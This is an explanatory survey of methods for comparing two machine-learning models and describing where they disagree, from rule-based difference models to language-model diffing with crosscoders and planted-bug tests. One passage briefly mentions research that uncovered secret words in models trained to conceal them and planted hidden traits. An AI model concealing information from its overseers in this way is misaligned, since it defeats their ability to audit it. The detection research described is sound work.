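New mistakes can do more harm than old ones, because people have learned where they can rely on the old model. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) cites the example of a system that predicts hospital readmissions. Its users trusted it for elderly patients, for whom it was very accurate. An update improved overall accuracy but introduced errors for those patients, which could have led to worse decisions.

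### A model of the disagreement

Counting disagreements doesn't tell a developer what the inputs have in common. A difference model can, because it learns to predict where they occur. For models f and g, its target is

Δ(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

The developer can compute this target by running both models on any collection of inputs, without access to the inside of either.

Suppose a bank has two models for loan applications. Income and debt are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. Model A approves if income exceeds 50. Model B approves if income exceeds 40 and debt is below 20. Two rules describe every disagreement:

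| Rule | Model A | Model B | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income > 50 and debt ≥ 20 | Approve | Reject | 40% |
| 40 < income ≤ 50 and debt < 20 | Reject | Approve | 2% |

The models disagree on 42 percent of applicants. They both approve 10 percent and both reject 48 percent.

With real models, a complete list of rules may be too long to read. A shorter list has lower fidelity, meaning that it matches the true disagreements less closely. Here, the first rule alone covers 95 percent of the disagreements (40 of the 42 percentage points), and the models disagree on every applicant it covers. The single rule "income > 40" covers all the disagreements, but the models agree on 30 percent of the applicants it covers.

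The result also depends on which applicants are in the sample. If all of them had incomes between 40 and 50, the models would disagree on 20 percent of them, and in each case only B would approve. A difference model fitted to these applicants could not recover the first rule, which covers most of the disagreements in the wider population.

### Rules from a decision tree

DeltaXplainer, the method of Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, finds such rules automatically for two versions of a model:

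1. Combine the training inputs of both versions.
2. Mark each input according to whether the versions disagree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these marks, with a minimum number of inputs per leaf.
4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule, and merge repeated conditions on the same feature into one range.

The leaves of a tree don't overlap, so each input matches at most one rule. The minimum leaf size controls how many rules a person has to read.

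To test the method, Rida and colleagues took 10,000 records in time order and altered the later part by adding random noise, shuffling feature values, or shifting some features by a fixed amount. They trained one random forest on the earlier part and another on all the records. The table shows average results over ten runs on electricity price data. Precision is the share of flagged inputs on which the models disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules flag.

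| Alteration | Minimum leaf size | Rules | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 input | 61.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 1% of inputs | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Shuffling | 1 input | 549.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Shuffling | 1% of inputs | 30.3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Shift | 1 input | 45.0 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Shift | 1% of inputs | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

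DeltaXplainer worked well for the shift, where the disagreements were concentrated in a few places. Raising the minimum leaf size cut the list from 45 rules to about eight with almost no loss of fidelity.

With noise, a difference model can have high accuracy but still perform poorly, because disagreements are rare. The figures imply that the two forests disagreed on only about 5 percent of inputs, so a model that always predicted "agree" would be about 95 percent accurate. A difference model can beat that accuracy only if more than half of the inputs it flags are real disagreements. On one version of a synthetic loan dataset, the tree was 99 percent accurate with noise but found only 12 percent of the disagreements. Reports on difference models should therefore include precision and recall.

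The figures Rida and colleagues report imply that, after shuffling, the forests disagreed on roughly 45 percent of inputs, although the paper describes the differences as sparse. These disagreements were scattered over so many small regions that even 550 rules covered only half of them. No short list of rules would describe them faithfully, and a developer should treat a short list with low recall as a few examples of the disagreements.

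The published rules for the loan data show how much the sample matters. After the shift, four rules covered 6.4 percent of the inputs, and all four required a salary above about 170,825. One also required an age above 109, and another an age above 129. The shift created these impossible ages, so the rules correctly describe where the forests differ on the altered data but would be useless to a bank.

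### Placing differences within each model's logic

A difference model predicts where two models disagree but doesn't show how either one reaches its decisions. An alternative is to imitate each model with a readable surrogate and compare the surrogates. In the loan example, one surrogate would be "income > 50" and the other "income > 40 and debt < 20". Comparing them gives the same two regions and also shows which model approves in each.

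Two surrogates can look very different even when the models they approximate are similar. If income and education are closely correlated, one surrogate may use income and the other education. Nair and colleagues address this problem with a method they call grounding. They describe the old model by a set of rules, then fit rules to the new model with a penalty for each old rule dropped. With 10,000 training inputs and a penalty of 0.001, dropping a rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10 errors.

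The program then matches each old rule with the most similar new one. One measure of similarity is the number of inputs that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy at least one. In the loan example, 10 percent of applicants satisfy both approval rules and 52 percent satisfy at least one, so the similarity is 0.19. A second measure compares the wording of the rules and gives 0.33, because both rules set a lower limit on income but the limits differ, and only one rule has a condition on debt.

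To check whether the method could recover a known change, Nair and colleagues picked one rule, changed the training labels of inputs it covered, and retrained the model. With a small penalty and a large enough change, the comparison almost always identified the altered rule. A penalty of 0.1 was too high, because it kept old rules that the data no longer supported.

They also compared two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A random forest was 80 percent accurate and a boosted tree model 84 percent, but their rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44. Two pairs of rules matched, and four other rules applied only to the boosted trees. However, the surrogate for the random forest gave the wrong label on 19 percent of the training data, so some of the apparent differences between the models may come from errors in the surrogate.

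Haldar and colleagues grow both surrogates as a single tree for as long as possible. At each node, the program normally chooses the one split that works best for both models together. It minimises

H(f, t, X, y₁) + H(f, t, X, y₂),

where f is a feature, t a threshold, X the inputs at the node, y₁ and y₂ the two models' labels, and H a measure of how mixed the labels are after the split. If a single split can separate either model's labels perfectly, the tree divides into two subtrees, one for each model. A disagreement region is the overlap of two leaves with different labels below the same division.

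Across all datasets, the joint trees needed an average of 21 rules to describe the disagreements, while separate surrogates needed 337. The joint trees were almost as precise but had about 23 percent lower recall. The averages conceal large differences between pairs of models:

| Data and pair of models | Inputs with disagreement | Joint tree: precision / recall / rules | Separate trees: precision / recall / rules |
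|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, least similar accuracy | 20% | 0.96 / 0.88 / 18 | 0.96 / 0.88 / 70 |
| Census income, most similar accuracy | 8% | 0.46 / 0.16 / 17 | 0.45 / 0.29 / 155 |
| Credit lines, most similar accuracy | 17% | 0.25 / 0.06 / 15 | 0.30 / 0.19 / 234 |
| Waveforms, most similar accuracy | 11% | 0.10 / 0.02 / 9 | 0.17 / 0.32 / 725 |

Flagging every input would give a precision equal to the share of inputs on which the models disagree. The joint tree for the waveforms did no better than this chance level. The method did best on the least similar pair of models and worst on some of the pairs a developer would find hardest to choose between.

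An ordinary difference tree of the same depth needed even fewer rules than the joint tree, averaging about 11 against 16 in a second comparison. Haldar and colleagues report that F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were on average 90 percent higher for joint trees. This average is misleading because the ordinary tree scored almost zero on some datasets, so a small gain there became a huge percentage. On the least similar pair of models for the census data, both kinds of tree scored 0.92. The overall difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

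The main reason to use a joint tree is to see where the two models' decision logic diverges. In one case, a company had modified an advertising model because it overestimated how many people who didn't own homes would respond to an advertisement. The joint tree showed that the modified model predicted responses from some non-homeowners younger than 25 or older than 34 for whom the original had predicted none, so the correction had made the overestimate worse for these people.

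### More than two models

Developers often have several candidate models with similar scores. In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) built pools of models whose scores were within five percentage points of each other. Depending on the dataset, at least one model disagreed with the rest on 10.64 to 28.81 percent of validation inputs. Adding models to a pool can raise this share but can't lower it, so figures for pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

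The DIG method looks for disagreements on the straight lines between training inputs. It connects each input to nearby ones if the models give the two different labels or already disagree on one of them. It then repeatedly halves each connection that may cross a boundary and runs all the models on each new midpoint.

In one example, two loan applicants each have a debt of 10, and their incomes are 30 and 70. Both models reject the first applicant and approve the second. At the midpoint, an income of 50, only model B approves. The next midpoints are 40, where both models reject, and 60, where both approve. After two more rounds, the program has narrowed the disagreement to incomes between 40 and 52.5. The models actually disagree between 40 and 50, which is 80 percent of that interval but only 25 percent of the original range from 30 to 70.

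For a new input, DIG reports the nearest intervals and the training inputs at either end. On five datasets, between 83 and 97 percent of an average interval lay in a real disagreement region. But DIG can miss regions even when its intervals are accurate. On data about customers leaving a company, the intervals were 94 percent correct, but DIG had an F1 score of only 0.45 at predicting which new customers the pool would disagree on.

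Renard and colleagues also clustered the disagreements in a pool of models trained on Boston housing data. One cluster contained districts with high crime rates, which were poorly represented in the training data, so the developer could collect more examples from such districts. This dataset has few features, however, and in one with hundreds, the straight line between two real inputs may pass through many impossible inputs.

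*Controversy Rules* takes a more global approach. In it, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018) search for describable groups in which several classifiers disagree unusually often. They measure disagreement on an input by the entropy of the predicted labels,

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of classifiers that predict class c. If five classifiers split three to two, H is 0.97. If they split four to one, it is 0.72, and if they all agree, it is 0. With only two classifiers, H is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, so its average over a group is simply the disagreement rate.

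The program tries combinations of up to three conditions, keeps the 25 most promising at each stage, and ignores groups with less than 4 percent of the data. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, the average entropy was 0.29. It was highest, at 0.84, for 52 men who had boarded at Cherbourg and travelled in first or second class. For many of these men, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, predicted survival while most of the other classifiers predicted death.

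A controversial group may therefore reflect a single unusual classifier. On a mushroom dataset, naive Bayes made 219 errors and the other four classifiers made two in total, so the most controversial mushrooms were the ones naive Bayes misclassified. To give more weight to errors, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues added five copies of the true label to the five predictions. The top group in the Titanic dataset then became women over 23 in third class.

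### Explaining the difference model

A difference model doesn't have to be readable if the developer can explain its predictions. Maier's 2022 thesis, *Explaining the differences of decision boundaries in trained classifiers*, proposed Mocca-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for a classifier that combines the outputs of two models, then clusters these explanations. Maier tested the method on models with known differences.

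The loan example shows why clustering can help. Let the model to be explained be Δ, which is 1 for a disagreement, and fill in absent features from the whole population of applicants. The Shapley values then depend only on the region an applicant belongs to:

| Region | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A approves | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Only B approves | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Both approve | 0.14 | −0.56 | −0.42 |

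Each sum is the value of Δ minus its average of 0.42. Clustering the explanations would separate the two disagreement regions, even though Δ is 1 in both. But both features have positive values in each region, so they don't show which model approves. Subtracting one model's Shapley values from the other's would show this.

### Which model is right?

Without true labels, the bank can't tell from the rules whether the high earners with debts whom B rejects would have been good customers.

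With two classes, the bank needs labels only where the models disagree, because everywhere else both are right or both are wrong. Suppose it checks 100 randomly chosen disagreements and finds that A was right in 60 of them. A's accuracy is then about 0.42 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 8 percentage points, higher than B's. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of disagreements in which A is right runs from about 50 to 69 percent, so A's advantage could be very small. The bank may also be unable to get the labels. If it already uses B, it will never learn whether the applicants B rejected would have repaid.

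When labels are available, *Learning-From-Disagreement*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), can show where each model does better. The researchers, who worked at the payment company Visa, used six steps:

1. Score every input with models A and B.
2. For each model, select the same share of inputs with the highest scores, such as the top 15 percent.
3. Set aside the inputs selected by only one model.
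4. Use the true labels to separate correct selections from false alarms.
5. In each of these two groups, train a classifier to tell A's selections from B's.
6. Explain both classifiers with Shapley values.

This avoids the problem of rare disagreements, because the classifiers in step 5 are given only inputs on which the models disagree. Both models select the same number of inputs, so the two sets of inputs selected by only one model are equal in size before the split by true label.

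The classifiers can use properties that neither model received as input. For example, a developer comparing spam filters A and B might count the capitalised words in each message that only one filter flagged. If B flagged most of the spam with many capitalised words, it is better at catching such spam. If B also flagged most of the legitimate mail with many capitalised words, its better detection comes with more false alarms on such mail.

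Wang and colleagues applied the method to models that check whether a merchant registered as a restaurant really is one. They summarised two and a half years of transactions from about 3.8 million merchants in 70 properties. They first compared a tree model with a recurrent network, which processes transactions in order. The tree model had the higher AUC, but the network did better on another standard measure, so the overall scores did not show which model to choose. The explanations showed that the network was better at recognising restaurants active on many days, while the tree model was better at recognising less active ones.

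Such a finding applies only to the two models compared. When the researchers compared the same recurrent network with a convolutional one, which looks for local patterns, the recurrent network was better with the *less* active restaurants. It also raised fewer false alarms for less active merchants of other kinds. A developer could use this to send each merchant to the model that better handles its level of activity.

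The method can also show that an expected advantage is missing. Wang and colleagues had data on more than 40 million advertisement views and expected a recurrent network to benefit from knowing their order. But measures of how active a user or site had been never ranked among the most important of the 168 properties. The experts suspected that ten days of data were too few and that the sequences were unreliable because the data had no proper identifier for users.

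These explanations describe the classifier trained in step 5, so their quality is limited by how well it separates the two sets of selections. Importance rankings can also mislead. In the comparison of the two networks, the property with the largest average Shapley values barely distinguished between them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a measure of contrast, which is high if a property takes clearly different values when it points to A than when it points to B.

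Rules and plots of this kind need features that a person can understand. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel would be useless, so Haldar and colleagues left images and language as an open problem. Later methods describe such differences with concepts or with sentences written by language models.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

Developers of language models want to know which questions a model is likely to start getting wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu investigated this in August 2026. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly answered "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" with "blue whale", but Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

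They studied five updates between open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025. A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, served as an extreme case because the new model was much stronger. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with two benchmarks for each.

The simplest warning signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Sheng and Lu tested whether other signals improved on it. Some measured how differently the two versions treated the same text. Likelihood drift, for instance, is

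Δ = NLL_old(y_new) − NLL_new(y_new),

where y_new is the new model's answer and NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. A high value means that the new model considers its answer much more likely than the old model does.

For each signal, they fitted a simple classifier to predict negative flips among the questions the old model had answered correctly. They used AUC to measure how well the classifier's risk scores ranked negative flips above the other questions.

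The best signal depended on the task and the update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the strongest predictor, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85 on the larger benchmark. On harder mathematics, likelihood drift improved the predictions for three of the five main updates. Signals of this kind also helped most often with programming, but the benefit varied between updates. Combining several signals was rarely better than using the best one.

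The old model's low confidence only partly predicted negative flips. It predicted them fairly well on multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on one of the programming benchmarks. That benchmark had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, so its results are uncertain.

A developer usually doesn't know which questions the old model would answer correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the AUC of the new model's confidence on the larger multiple-choice benchmark fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This is probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't negative flips.

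Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, the better signal caught between 29 and 40 percent of the negative flips. But the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a benchmark with 164 programming problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results.

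## How are differences between deep networks expressed as concepts or sentences?

Rules about columns such as income and debt don't work for images or free text. The same pixel may show an animal's ear in one photograph and grass in another, and rules about single words can't capture features such as sarcasm, which depend on the whole text.

The networks' embeddings can't serve as columns either, because two networks have no shared internal features. The 12th number in one network's embedding has no counterpart in the other's, and the two lists may have different lengths. But both networks can process the same inputs, so a developer can compare which inputs have similar embeddings in each network. The developer can also give a language model examples of how the two networks behave and ask it to describe the difference in sentences.

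### Groups that only one network forms

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, introduce a method called RDX. It looks for images that are close together in the embedding of network A but not in that of network B:

1. Run both networks on the same images and compute the distance between every pair of embeddings within each network.
2. Replace the distances with ranks, so that an image's third-closest neighbour is at distance 3. This makes the two networks comparable even if their embeddings have different scales.
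3. Compare the ranks d_A and d_B of each pair: G = tanh(γ · (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B)).
4. Convert the result into an affinity, F = exp(−β · G), which is high for pairs that are closer in A.
5. Cluster the images by affinity, using the same kind of graph clustering as SpRAy. Discard the cluster with the lowest average affinity, which contains images that both networks arrange in a similar way.
6. From each remaining cluster, show a grid of 9 to 25 images with high affinity to each other.

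The division in step 3 gives more weight to close neighbours. Suppose one pair of images has rank 1 in A and 101 in B, and another has ranks 500 and 600. The ranks differ by 100 in both cases, but only the first pair are close neighbours in either network. With γ and β set to 1, G is about −1 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second, so their affinities are 2.7 and 1.2. Swapping A and B reveals the groups that only B forms.

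Two networks may also contain the same information in different arrangements. Kondapaneni and colleagues can remove such differences by first applying a linear transformation that makes one embedding as similar as possible to the other. The groups that remain are more likely to reflect a difference in what the networks have learned.

RDX was tested on pairs of networks with known differences. In one test, two small networks learned to read handwritten digits, some of them flipped vertically. One network had to give a digit the same label whether or not it was flipped, while the other had separate labels for flipped digits. RDX correctly showed that the first network mixed upright and flipped 6s, 7s and 9s, while the second kept flipped digits apart from upright ones.

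In another test, the embedding was a list of 112 predicted bird concepts, and the researchers deleted "spotted wing" from one copy. RDX showed groups in which the reduced copy mixed birds with and without spots.

The usual approach is to extract concepts from each network separately and then compare them, as in the same researchers' *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025). Separate extraction worked badly in these tests. For the birds, it produced nearly identical groups for both copies, such as seabirds and yellow birds, and none of them related to spots. In the digit tests, at most two of six groups reflected the known difference.

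RDX also scored best on the share of image pairs in the displayed grids that are closer in A than in B. RDX selects images by almost the same criterion, which partly guarantees this result, so the results on known differences are better evidence.

### Do the groups affect the labels?

Kondapaneni and colleagues then used pictures of four maple species to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A linear classifier identified the species correctly in 75.2 percent of the images when trained on the original CLIP's embeddings and 79.6 percent when trained on the fine-tuned version's.

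RDX found that only the fine-tuned network formed tight, separate groups for red maples' autumn leaves and silver maple leaves. The original network seemed to arrange the leaves more by colour or season. But classifiers trained on each embedding did reasonably well on these images, so the difference may hardly matter for the task.

Another group contained young, bushy trees near rocks and water, mostly silver maples. The fine-tuned version got eight of the nine images right and the original got four. This could explain some of the gap in accuracy, but nine images are too few to be sure. The network may also be recognising the water rather than the trees, a Clever Hans strategy that happens to work on this collection.

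A difference in embeddings therefore suggests a difference in labels but does not prove one. On ImageNet pictures of three kinds of primate, RDX found clear differences between two other networks, DINO and DINOv2. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and gibbons with white fur on their chins, while some of DINO's groups were based on fences or poor image quality. Yet linear classifiers on the two embeddings had nearly the same accuracy, 91.8 and 92.1 percent.

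*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes an ImageNet classifier that used the same mop-like concept to recognise mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. A more accurate version had a separate concept for the dog. A developer could test whether this difference matters by counting how often each classifier confuses mops with Komondors.

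RDX compares every pair of images, so ten times as many images need a hundred times as much memory, and its largest test used about 5,000 images. The image grids it produces also can't easily convey a gradual property such as roundness. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) applies RDX's difference function while training one network to imitate another.

### Describing examples with a language model

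A person still has to work out what the images in a grid have in common. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two classifiers directly. The prompt contains a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs, an explanation of what the features mean, and a request for the ranges of values in which the outputs differ.

Doda and colleagues check a description by giving it to a second language model, along with new inputs and one classifier's outputs. The language model then has to predict the other classifier's outputs. They tested VERBA on tables about blood donors, diabetes and cars, with pairs of logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks. The two models in a pair differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points but disagreed on the label for 15 to 30 percent of inputs.

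The table shows results for descriptions written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when the classifiers disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of inputs. The last row is a baseline that ignores the description and copies the known classifier's output.

| Data and models | Correct where the classifiers disagree | Correct where they agree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors, logistic regressions | 70% | 75% | 74% |
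| Blood donors, decision trees | 63% | 81% | 77% |
| Blood donors, decision trees with their rules supplied | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| Diabetes, logistic regressions | 58% | 87% | 79% |
| Cars, logistic regressions | 54% | 82% | 75% |
| Copying the known output | 0% | 100% | 75–80% |

Doda and colleagues emphasise overall accuracies of up to 80 percent, or 90 percent when the trees' rules are supplied, but copying does nearly as well as most of the descriptions. Accuracy on the disagreements is more informative. For the decision trees without their rules, about half of the donors that the evaluator marked as disagreements would be real disagreements, compared with fewer than a quarter of donors selected at random. The descriptions therefore contain some information but are imprecise. Supplying the rules raises the share to about 73 percent, but a developer who has two readable trees has less need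 for a description.

These tests used only small models and tables, for which difference models already work. VERBA needs only inputs and outputs, so it could also be applied to text, but the tests don't show that it works there.

### Inputs designed to split two models

A random sample may contain few disagreements, especially between two good models. SLED, the method of Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, creates its own examples. It starts with a random input s and changes it step by step to reduce

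L = α · CE(f₁(s), f₂(s)) + β · d(O, s).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the two classifiers' predicted probabilities differ greatly. Setting α to −1 pushes the predictions apart, and setting it to 1 brings them together. The distance d keeps s close to O, a set of ten real inputs. The weight β is 10 if s is too far from these inputs and 0.05 otherwise. For two loan models, the program would adjust an invented applicant's income and debt until one model approved the loan and the other rejected it, while keeping the applicant realistic. The method needs gradients, so it can't be used on decision trees.

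With text, the optimisation produces an embedding instead of a sentence. SLED replaces it with the closest sentence from a collection written by a language model for the task. GPT-4o then reads the two sets of examples and describes when the classifiers agree and when they don't. According to GPT-4o, two hate speech detectors disagreed on posts that express frustration, sarcasm or ironic criticism of social problems.

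Malladi and colleagues tested SLED on three text tasks and ten tables. Another language model read each description and predicted whether the classifiers would agree on particular inputs. In the table below, "own examples" means the inputs used to write the description. The classifiers agreed on half of the unseen inputs, so guessing would score 0.50. The baseline for text was a language model with access to all the classifiers' training data. For tables, it was the best of four versions of older explanation methods, including LIME.

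| Task | Own examples: SLED / baseline | Unseen inputs: SLED / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.38 |
| Average of ten tables | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.50 |

Descriptions should be judged on unseen inputs, because a description can score well on its own examples by listing them. Malladi and colleagues suspect that this happened when they supplied only five examples. On the wine data, SLED scored 0.97 on its own examples but 0.61 on unseen wines. One of its wine descriptions gives ranges for nine chemical properties. The range for volatile acidity is 0.08 to 0.554 when the classifiers disagree and 0.0845 to 0.5809 when they agree, so this property hardly helps to tell the cases apart.

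Staying close to real data was essential, because without the distance term, scores on unseen inputs fell to about 0.50 for most of the tables. However, the baselines for tables were weak. They did no better than guessing, and one scored only 0.31, which suggests that methods designed to explain a single model adapted poorly to this task.

Ten computer science students who read SLED's descriptions were right 63.5 percent of the time when predicting whether two classifiers would agree, but they rated the descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness. Prediction would also be harder on real data than on a balanced test. For example, if two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of inputs, and a reader is right 70 percent of the time both when they agree and when they disagree, only about one in five of the disagreements the reader predicts will be real.

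### Comparing language models

Language models can differ in many ways besides the labels they assign, so researchers compare their behaviour more broadly. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature that is active mainly in texts about cooking, for example, can be labelled "cooking". A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a direction in each model's embedding. If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other, the feature belongs mostly to the first.

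A simpler approach is to ask a language model how two sets of answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods started from two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts:

- The plain method had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar ones and summarised each group in a sentence.
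- The feature method ran all the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, picked the features that were active more often for one model, and turned them into sentences.

Kempf and colleagues evaluated the descriptions on five criteria. Frequency is the share of 500 new prompts on which a language-model judge rates the described behaviour as stronger in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the model named in the description shows the behaviour more strongly. The acceptance rate is the share of descriptions that fit the data the method derived them from. The last two criteria are how interesting and how abstract each description is, which other language models rated from 1 to 5.

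| Description (shortened) | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice | Plain | 3.4% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Plain | 82.6% | 94.2% | 4.0 |
| Newer Gemini uses tables | Plain | 11.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
| Newer Gemini uses more pipe and hyphen characters for tables | Features | 9.2% | 95.7% | 1.3 |

The two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate, frequent and interesting overall. The plain method's descriptions were more abstract, and more of them usually passed the acceptance check. The plain method is the better starting point for most developers because it is simpler and its descriptions are easier to use. The feature method is better for details such as punctuation and mathematical notation.

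Both methods compare the models' answers, and both missed a planted difference. One model had learned to assume that its user was female, but the assumption rarely showed in its answers to these prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it.

Methods that use the models' internals may find such differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every next token, which can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to that training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtract one model's embedding from the other's and use a trained network to turn the result into a sentence. This revealed the secret word for most of the models that had learned to conceal one. The method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting harmful tendencies.

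Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model because ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Strengthening each feature changed the answers of the model it came from as expected, but had almost no effect when they tried it in the other model.

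These examples were selected successes, and most of the features that appeared to belong to only one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder three times with different random seeds, the feature for the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. They recommend using the method to find candidate differences that people then test.

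A difference in general behaviour matters for a shared classification task only if it changes labels. Suppose a company uses two language models to label comments as toxic or harmless. If one model takes sarcasm literally, it may label sarcastic comments differently from the other. The company can check this by comparing how often the models' labels differ on sarcastic comments and on other comments. If one model uses tables more often, that doesn't matter unless the formatting prevents a program from reading the label.

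### Fluent but wrong

Language models can write equally convincing descriptions that contradict each other. Doda and colleagues print Claude's and GPT-4o's descriptions of two logistic regressions that predict blood donation. Both descriptions identify nearly the same range of values, but Claude wrote that model 1 predicts a donation in that range and model 2 doesn't, while GPT-4o wrote the reverse. Unless the two prompts numbered the models differently, at least one description is wrong. Both descriptions also give negative numbers for how often people had donated, because the researchers had rescaled the data, and a reader couldn't convert these numbers back.

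Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how many plausible descriptions of the differences between two models fail when tested on new answers. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A judge then scores how well new answers fit that description, without being shown which model wrote them. Pope and colleagues accept a description only if the scores distinguish the two models, with a statistical correction that aims to keep false discoveries to 5 percent of the accepted descriptions.

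About 108 of 135 descriptions passed on one set of prompts for a model trained to imitate another model's reasoning, but only about 41 of 135 passed for a model in which researchers had edited particular facts. Some of the rejected descriptions may be true but describe differences too subtle to detect. Still, a developer who read all 135 without testing them would probably believe many false ones.

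Passing the test doesn't prove that a description names the right difference. Pope and colleagues also instructed one copy of a model to adopt a known persona. About 65 percent of the sets of prompts produced a description that matched the persona. The matching descriptions separated the two copies with an average AUC of 0.96, but the others still reached 0.90, typically because they named a related trait. Similarly, "uses more emotional language" might predict which of two toxicity detectors will flag a comment when the real cause is a few particular swear words. Changing only those words would show which explanation is right.

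The describing model can introduce its own bias. In SLED's text tests, the examples were chosen from sentences written by a language model, so they could not show a disagreement over slang that the language model never used. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find differences, summarise them and judge the results, even when comparing two versions of Gemini. Its judgements were sometimes inconsistent. For example, two travel articles advised modest dress "especially for women", but it labelled only one as assuming a female reader.

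Using a judge from another developer can expose some of these errors, but two language models may make the same mistakes. A direct count is better where possible, because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the description by searching the Gemini answers for table formatting, which appeared in 0.7 percent of the older version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's.

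## Do explanations lead people to the right diagnosis?

People can misread a heatmap or a group of images as easily as they can believe a fluent but false description. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it, or by asking people to diagnose a model without a planted fault and checking each diagnosis on more inputs. In these tests, explanations were more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for finding an unsuspected one.

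### Planted bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four bugs in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on them. It compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the attributions revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest | Heatmaps marked the background |
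| Wrong training labels | They flipped 10 percent of the labels | Little: an image's heatmap looked similar whether the model had learned the right label for it or the wrong one (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights | They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top | With some methods, including variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmaps hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Little to the eye: heatmaps often resembled those of a model trained on clothes, although most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

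The classifier with the spurious background did rely on it, as shown by its 97 percent accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. Heatmaps from all 15 methods resembled what the researchers expected from such a model, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98. Against a stricter standard, in which all the relevance had to lie on the background, two methods scored below 0.08.

In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and attributions, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings for three of the models, by attribution method.

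| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

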